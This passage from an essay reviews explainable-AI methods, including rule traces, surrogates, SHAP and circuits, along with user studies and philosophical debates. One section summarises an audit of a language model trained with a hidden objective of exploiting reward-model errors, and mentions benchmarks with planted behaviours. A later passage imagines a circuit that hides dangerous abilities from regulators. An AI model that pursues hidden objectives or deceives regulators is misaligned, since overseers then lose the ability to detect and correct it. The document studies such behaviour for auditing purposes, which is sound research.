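| Rule trace | Which condition stopped the rule? | At (0, 0), no smoke or no heat, depending on the order |
| Decision tree | Which tests led to this output? | At (1, 0), "smoke, no heat" or just "no heat" |
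| Equal-weight surrogate | How much does a signal add on average? | 1/2 |
| Local surrogate | How much does it add if cases near (1, 1) count more? | 2/3 |
| SHAP, four equally likely inputs | How do we divide the difference from the average output? | 3/8 each at (1, 1) |
| SHAP, all-off baseline | How do we divide the difference from a room without smoke or heat? | 1/2 each at (1, 1) |
| Zeroing the hidden unit | What does the network do without it? | P never sounds; Q sounds whenever there is smoke |
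| Patching from (1, 1) | Where is the hidden value enough to set off the alarm? | Everywhere in P; only where there is smoke in Q |

None of these answers explains why smoke with heat should set off an alarm. Such a justification depends on facts about fires. Chagger (2018), in *The performance of multi-sensors in fire and false alarm tests*, explains that steam, dust and aerosol sprays can look like smoke to a detector but produce little heat. Chagger tested 35 detectors that sense both smoke and heat, and in all five false-alarm tests they responded later on average than ordinary smoke detectors. The simplest of the 35 do not require heat, but become more sensitive to smoke when they detect heat.

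Because our alarm requires both signals, it could also stay silent while a mattress smouldered. NIST (2008), the US standards institute, set test fires in two homes and found that heat alarms responded to smouldering fires only after these had burst into flames. Every explanation in the table would still be correct if our alarm failed this way.

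## Whether explanations helped the people who used them

Every explanation of our fire alarm was correct, but an installer deciding where to put the alarm might learn little from any of them. Usefulness is therefore a separate standard from faithfulness, and we can measure it only by giving people explanations and observing how well they do their tasks.

### Levels of evaluation and three outcomes

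In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special training, do a simplified task, such as guessing a model's output.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers score a stand-in for usefulness, such as the size of a tree.

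Craven and Shavlik used a functionally grounded evaluation when they counted the conditions in TREPAN's trees. Such counts are easy to make, but they are evidence of usefulness only if other studies have shown that people do better with smaller trees.

Studies with people also measure different outcomes. A loan officer who reads explanations may trust the model more, predict its outputs better, or make better loans. But an officer who trusts the model completely will repeat all its mistakes. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists satisfaction and trust, the user's understanding of the system, and the joint performance of person and machine as separate measures. It counts distrust as a good result when the system deserves it. The students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky classifier, a bad model, rightly came to trust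 it less.

### What doctors wanted and auditors accepted

The MYCIN team named user acceptance as one of the five purposes of explanation. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 doctors what a computer adviser should be able to do. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who had received the questionnaire.

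The doctors rated 15 demands on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain diagnoses and treatment decisions came first, at 1.42. The demand that a system never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. These ratings don't show that doctors cared more about explanations than accuracy, because the second demand required perfection, and the doctors were never asked to choose between a more accurate system and one that explained itself better.

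Teach and Shortliffe's survey recorded what doctors said they wanted but did not test whether explanations improved their decisions. Most of the doctors in the sample had academic ties, so Teach and Shortliffe warn that they cannot generalize with certainty to doctors nationally. In their recommendations, however, they see no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked twenty practising auditors to judge the conclusions of a simulated expert system that gave traces, justifications or accounts of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. This fits Clancey's and Swartout's view that traces left out something users needed.

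But the study was small, and acceptance is a risky measure of success because a convincing justification can lead people to accept a wrong conclusion. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check, which is also where such mistakes could do the most harm.

*The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (Arnold, Clark and colleagues, 2006) reports a study of 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency professionals, who followed a system's advice more when explanations were available. This is better evidence that explanations influenced them than their stated attitudes would be, but following advice improves a decision only if the advice is better than what the professional would have decided alone.

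### Predicting a model's output

Designers of readable models claim that people can work out what the model will do, and researchers can test this by asking people to try. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reviews several such studies. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered questions more accurately, faster and more confidently with decision tables than with the other formats tested. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared rule lists with decision sets, whose rules do not depend on their order. People with decision sets answered questions about the model faster and more accurately, and they were three times as accurate when describing a class in words.

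In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested how well people could predict a model's output and how well they made decisions with its help, in experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight input variables. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its output. Participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

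People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Seeing a model's weights made participants worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

The weights were a faithful explanation, and participants could better predict the output of the simplest version, which is the goal of simulatability. Even so, showing people how the model worked made them less likely to catch its errors. The participants were not property experts, so the result may not hold for experts. But the experiment does show that people who can better predict a model's output don't necessarily make better decisions with it.

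Experts can misread explanations as well. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two tools, SHAP and an additive model designed to be readable. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people typically don't use such tools as their designers intended. Data scientists misunderstood the additive model too, so replacing SHAP with a readable model would not by itself have solved the problem.

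### People and models deciding together

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured the decisions people made with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Earlier studies had often used a model that was more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would improve their results.

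People made better decisions when they saw the model's answer and its confidence, but adding explanations did not improve their decisions further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

If a person and a model are equally accurate, explanations that make the person accept the model's answers more often, whether right or wrong, don't improve the final decisions. Suppose the two disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Each must be right on 15 of those 30. If the person accepts the model's answer in 40% of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, the final answer is correct in 6 cases where the model was right and 9 where the person was, for a total of 15. If explanations raise acceptance to 60%, the numbers become 9 and 6, which still total 15. The total rises only if the person accepts the model's right answers more often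 than its wrong ones. With 60% acceptance when the model is right and 40% when it is wrong, the total is 18.

An explanation therefore has to help people tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, which even a faithful one may not do.

### Teaching people what a program learned

Donald Michie (1988) proposed three increasingly strict criteria for a program that learns from data. It meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach what it has learned to people, who must then perform better than they would by studying the data alone. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it, this "turns explanation into an empirical question". A program that learns a short rule list meets the strong criterion, but its developers still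 have to show that reading the list improves people's performance.

Muggleton and colleagues describe their study as the first demonstration of the ultra-strong criterion. They tested 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and the programming language Prolog. The task used an invented chemistry whose hidden rule had the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y".

In one group of 22 students, only one managed to work out the rule from examples. The other 21 averaged 1.76 on a test of applying it. After they read the rules that a learning program called Metagol had found in the same examples, they averaged 5.24 on a second test.

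Practice could explain part of that gain, but a separate group of 21, who read the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33 on their only test. This is good evidence that the rules helped. However, the students could read Prolog, and because the learned rules were correct, predicting what they implied was the same as getting the right answer. With the pneumonia data, people who learned the program's rule would have learned that asthma lowers the risk.

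Correct explanations can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, because most adults already know the ordinary game. A program learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty, and the program's rule for winning in two moves is to create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. The researchers turned the rules into text and pictures.

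The main comparison involved 58 online participants with middling initial scores, half of whom saw explanations. Those who saw explanations did significantly better on positions winnable in two moves than those who learned from examples alone, but their performance on positions winnable in three moves fell after the explanations. The three-move rule contains the two-move rule, so players have to imagine more positions and remember more conditions.

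Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if people can learn it and applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it. They call this range the "cognitive window". Explanations did not help participants with one-move wins, which people can find simply by looking for a winning line. The proposal is plausible, but the experiment tested it on only three kinds of position in one game.

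Earlier studies in this line relied on experts to turn learned rules into readable text. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models instead. Participants learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would divide the possible locations most evenly. They then tried the same strategy on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 received no explanations, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short ones written by experts.

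The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, those with expert-written explanations did better on circuits than either of the other groups. That result needs to be tested in a new trial, because the researchers found it only after dividing the participants into subgroups.

Before the trial, the researchers also had language models rate explanations. The models rated the new method's output above the templates that experts had written by hand for earlier studies, although those templates had helped people learn. Explanations with more depth and detail got higher ratings, and the templates stated only the central rule. A high rating from a language model is therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help people learn.

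### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

Explanations of a network's internal computation have a different audience, mostly researchers who want to find out what is wrong with a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this use in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model with the hidden objective of earning high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, even by exploiting those models' known errors. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

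Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This exercise comes close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded level, because researchers did a realistic version of their own job and the organizers knew the right answer. But we cannot tell how much the autoencoders contributed. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and searching the data might have been enough. A fairer test would give several teams the same data and let only some of them use autoencoders. That comparison is especially important because autoencoders had done poorly against simpler baselines in other tests.

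Later studies used AI agents instead of human teams, which makes it practical to repeat an audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* (2026) from 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Tools that performed well on their own often didn't help the investigating agent succeed more. In a study by Karvonen and colleagues, agents also gained nothing from tools for reading activations. These studies show only how well agents use such tools. An experienced researcher might get more from the same output, or might read too much into it, as the data scientists did with SHAP.

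### Comparisons that the studies do not allow

We can't use these results to rank the methods. Ye and Johnson compared traces, justifications and strategies on the same task, but measured only whether auditors accepted the advice, so their result doesn't show that justifications lead to better audits. We also can't compare it with the results for SHAP, because the data scientists were examining models rather than deciding whether to take advice.

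The teaching experiments are also hard to compare. Metagol's rules helped students who knew Prolog apply one relation, while the language models' explanations did not help online participants plan tests. The explanations, people and tasks all differed, and any of these could explain the different results. The auditing exercise included no doctors or loan applicants, so it doesn't show whether a circuit diagram would help either group.

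In their review for DARPA, Mueller and colleagues urged AI researchers to report participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. They also recommended asking users to predict a system's outputs and interviewing them afterwards. The bank could compare explanations directly by giving loan officers the same applications and model, then randomly assigning them rule lists, SHAP scores or no explanation. It would record how much the officers trusted the model, how well they predicted its outputs, and how many of the loans they granted were repaid.

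## Whether these methods pursue one goal

A trial that gives some loan officers rule lists and others SHAP scores compares them as two ways of doing the same job. The comparison is fair only if the people who developed these methods had the same goal, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether they did.

### The case for a single goal

Most of the researchers who built these methods wanted an account that is true of the model and that a person can understand. Davis's first criterion for MYCIN's traces was accuracy, and his second was comprehensibility. Craven and Shavlik measured how often TREPAN's trees agreed with a network, then counted the trees' conditions as a rough measure of readability. LIME's formula has one term for faithfulness to the model and another for the explanation's complexity. Wang and colleagues measured how much of GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary"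 their circuit preserved, and gave its attention heads names such as "name mover".

These groups worked on very different models, some of them decades apart, yet each devised its own measure of faithfulness, which suggests that their goals were related.

Erasmus and colleagues define interpreting as turning one explanation into a more understandable one, and their theory could unite the methods. An interpretation can be total or partial, global or local, and it can keep the structure of the original explanation or only approximate it. In these terms, TREPAN's tree is a global approximation and a LIME explanation is a local one.

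Páez rejects this theory. He argues that the accounts of scientific explanation behind it apply only to single events, such as one prediction, so they cannot cover a surrogate tree that stands for a whole model. He also argues that these accounts require explanations to be true, and surrogates never are. He adds that nobody can give a true account of even one prediction, because nobody can check the weights in a network's hidden layers, and many different sets of weights would predict equally well.

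Páez's claim about hidden weights holds for a bank's customers, who can only query the model, but not for the bank, which has the weights and can record the activations of any run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers with this access know the network exactly and can repeat their experiments perfectly. The objection about surrogates is harder to answer, because a theory that requires explanations to be true excludes surrogates, which are one of the most popular kinds of explanation.

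### Different reasons for wanting an explanation

Lipton examined the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretability and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. Some wanted to trust a model, and others wanted to find causes in the world, predict how a model would perform under new conditions, give decision-makers more information, or check that decisions were fair.

Trust alone can mean several things. If it means confidence that a model performs well, a good record of accuracy is enough. If it means being willing to hand over control, people also need to know which cases the model gets wrong. Lipton reasons that people lose nothing by handing over control if the model makes mistakes only where they would too. A model that fails on cases people find easy may always need supervision.

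An explanation can also serve one aim while undermining another. The credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple type of model partly because it is interpretable. As Lipton notes, people can improve their debt ratio, one of the model's inputs, by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any more able to repay. A clear account of the score therefore helps applicants both to contest a refusal and to manipulate the score.

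Lipton does find a common reason people ask for interpretations, which is that the measure used in training leaves out something that matters in practice. This explains why people keep asking, but not what would satisfy them. A hospital may worry that its model will fail when treatments change, while a court may worry about racial bias, and the same explanation may not help both.

Some of these aims may not require an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues report Krishnan's argument that the search for a definition of interpretability is misguided, because it treats every problem caused by opaque models as a lack of transparency when other solutions exist. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach to medicine. He considers opacity a problem only to the extent that it could keep a model from working on new patients or keep doctors and models from making good decisions together.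 One alternative he examines is reliabilism, which bases trust in a model on evidence that it is reliable.

Krishnan's argument works best when people can directly measure what they care about. A regulator can compare a bank's refusal rates for two groups without knowing how the model works. The argument is weaker for the pneumonia model, whose accuracy on test records didn't reveal the danger to asthma patients. It is also weaker for an applicant who wants to dispute a refusal, because they need to know the reason for it and an accuracy figure doesn't provide one. Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's claim about other solutions compelling but reply that it doesn't make defining interpretability pointless.

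### Explanations for different interventions

Yao (2021) argues in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* that there are several kinds of explanation and none can replace the others. He starts from a theory of causation in which X causes Y if changing X would change Y or its probability. An explanation identifies something we could change, so people who want to change different things need different explanations.

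Yao distinguishes four kinds of explanation. A diagnostic explanation identifies what in a trained model led to a particular output. An expectation explanation describes how a model behaves in general, for example by showing that its design only lets it add up the effects of its inputs. An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person, and we improve it by changing how we present the information. A role explanation justifies using the model in its social setting, and fixing a problem there might require a human reviewer or a new regulation.

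Under this pluralism, explanations still have to be true. Yao judges truth and understandability separately, and he requires an explication to rest on an accurate diagnosis of the model. He compares the different kinds of explanation to different questions about a wrong prescription. Confirming that a qualified doctor wrote it shows that the doctor was entitled to prescribe, but not that the doctor used the right test or read it correctly.

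His categories are still too broad in one respect. He describes diagnostic explanations as exposing a model's inner mechanisms, but includes LIME and Shapley values among them. Our two fire-alarm networks, P and Q, had identical Shapley values but different mechanisms. Repairing the hidden unit would require a different kind of diagnosis from finding out which sensor mattered.

Miller gives another reason to separate explanations by purpose. He describes a program that classifies small animals by their legs, eyes, wings and other features. A complete account of why it chose "spider" would list every feature it used, but someone who asks why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle" needs only the differences, such as eight legs instead of six. Miller adds that explanation is social, so a good explainer also considers what the listener already believes.

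Miller concentrates on everyday explanations of particular facts because he thinks users lose trust when they cannot follow a particular decision, not when they lack a general theory. His findings can therefore guide what a lender tells a loan applicant, but they don't show that a circuit researcher should stop at one or two causes. Contrast matters in both settings, though, since the result of activation patching depends on which run the researcher chooses for comparison.

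### The mechanist position

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook object to matching a separate method to every user and situation. They argue that this "divide-and-conquer strategy" leaves out how a system works as a whole. Similarly, EEG records electrical activity in the brain, but no number of recordings can reveal the brain's structure.

Their main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify it as a phone. An attribution method could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in the network that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A tester could also have discovered the mistake without examining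 the network, but only by thinking to put misleading labels on objects.

Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour into smaller functions, finding the parts that perform them, and putting the parts back together to test the account. The work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 followed this pattern. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five layers, but a few sentences are enough to describe its algorithm. The researchers tested the neurons on artificial curves with different colours and fills to rule out that they were recognizing particular curved objects.

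Kästner and Crook also answer the objection that large networks have too many parameters to study. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which often repeat, and that an abstract description may be enough. Another objection is that neuroscientists still cannot explain the brain after decades of work. Kästner and Crook think networks should be easier to explain, because researchers can read every weight and run any experiment they like. They admit that the work takes a lot of resources and recommend using mechanistic interpretability alongside simpler methods.

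The CLIP example is good evidence that separate attributions can miss a general cause, but weaker evidence that circuit research can explain a whole system. The curve circuit covers only one function in the early layers of an image classifier.

### What "mechanistic" means

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be model-level, explaining the network itself and not the software around it, such as tools or the procedure that picks each token. It must be ontic, referring to things that exist in the network instead of convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, giving a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. It must also be falsifiable.

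These conditions exclude a SHAP score, which gives no intermediate steps, and reading a language model's chain of thought, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify as studying the wider system. Under a strict reading, the attribution graph for Dallas and Austin, one of the field's best-known results, would not count as a complete explanation, because its error terms and fixed attention weights leave gaps in the chain of steps.

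Many people use the word "mechanistic" more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses. The narrow technical sense requires a claim about causes, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense refers to a particular movement of researchers, and the broad cultural sense covers the whole field of interpretability. A paper may therefore be called "mechanistic" because of who wrote it, even if it doesn't identify a mechanism.

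The loose usage appears to have continued. In *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone asks whether people apply the term to linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations. Someone replies that they do, citing posters from a 2026 workshop. This exchange is anecdotal, but it fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field settled on models instead of whole systems for historical reasons, so their definition partly reflects custom.

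### Whether a network has one correct description

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that each network has a single correct division into parts. Researchers often treat feature splitting as a defect of sparse autoencoders because the number of features an autoencoder finds depends on settings the researchers choose, but it is a defect only if there is one true list of features to find.

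Biologists accept more than one way of dividing a system into parts. They may treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and, in another, explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and neither is more real. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend judging a division of an artificial neural network by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

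Pluralism about levels of detail is a good answer when one description is a more detailed version of another. For example, a network might have a feature for Texas and, at a finer level, several features for Texan cities. But pluralism doesn't make two rival algorithms both true of the small XOR network, even though the network matched each of them perfectly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has one ideal explanation, but they agree that the best explanation for a particular person depends on that person's concepts and goals. Someone who needs a guarantee of safety will want a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. The two claims are compatible if people can describe the same computation in more or less detail.

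Williams and colleagues also reject a sharp division between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour. Researchers learn from behaviour what they need to explain, and unusual cases can rule out a proposed mechanism. Inputs between 0 and 1 could do this for P and Q.

### The four questions applied to each method

Each kind of explanation gives different answers to the four questions that opened this history:

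| Explanation | What it is about | Vocabulary | Main check | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | One run of a program | The program's own rules | Does it match the record of the run? | Doctors and programmers |
| Justification | Why a rule is right | Causes and facts in the subject | Is it true of the world? | Doctors and students |
| Readable model | The whole model and each output | Input variables and thresholds | Can a person work out the output by hand? | People who must check or contest decisions |
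| Surrogate | A model's outputs, everywhere or near one input | Variables, words or image patches chosen by an engineer | Does it give the same outputs as the model? | Users and developers of opaque models |
| Attribution | One output compared with a baseline | A number for each input variable | Do the numbers satisfy the chosen axioms? | Developers and data analysts |
| Circuit | The computation behind a task | Internal features, attention heads and connections | Do changes inside the network have the predicted effects? | Researchers |

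Apart from justification, the methods in the table share the broad aim of telling a person something true about a model in words that person can understand. They don't share a standard of success, because what counts as true depends on what the explanation is about, so no single test could show that one method's explanation is better than another's.

For Rudin's imagined arrest model, the surrogate that attributed predictions to race could pass its check, and the SHAP value for race depended on how we filled in absent inputs. Each check can give a correct result by its own standard, but only inspecting the computation settles whether the model uses race.

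We can judge methods with the same target by the same standard. For example, we can compare two surrogates by their fidelity to one network, and MIB compares circuits on the same tasks. We can also compare very different explanations by how much they help loan officers, but that measures usefulness for one job rather than faithfulness.

### What became of justification

Justification doesn't fit the shared aim because it is checked against facts about the world rather than against the model. Clancey and Swartout thought a medical program needed it, but most later researchers stopped requiring it, partly because learned rules have no author who can give reasons for them. Rudin makes the change explicit when she notes that "explanation" in this field means understanding how a model works, "as opposed to an explanation of how the world works".

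People still want justifications. Erasmus and colleagues report that some people want medical systems to be explainable because somebody has to justify the systems' decisions to patients. Suppose a network trained on past prescriptions has learned not to recommend tetracycline for children under eight. SHAP might show that age counted against the drug, and a circuit might show which units detect a young patient. A parent would not learn from either that the drug permanently stains growing teeth, which is the reason to avoid it.

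Yao's role explanations bring back a kind of justification. They give reasons for using a model in a hospital or court, whereas Clancey wanted reasons for each rule. A hospital could have good evidence that a model improves care overall and still be unable to justify a particular recommendation the model makes.

Finding a mechanism doesn't settle whether it is a good one. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another suppresses public figures' home addresses, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A search for deception might flag all three, but developers would want to remove only the one that misleads regulators. The reasons for keeping the other two concern privacy and patient safety, and they have to come from outside the network.

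Language models have made justifications much easier to produce. A chatbot that advises against tetracycline can also write a correct paragraph about how the drug damages children's teeth. That paragraph could be true even if the model reached its advice in some other way. The same holds for the explanations from Wick and Thompson's Rex, but not for those from XPLAIN. To connect the paragraph to the advice, researchers would have to show that a representation of the damage to teeth affected the recommendation, and doctors would still have to confirm that the damage is real.
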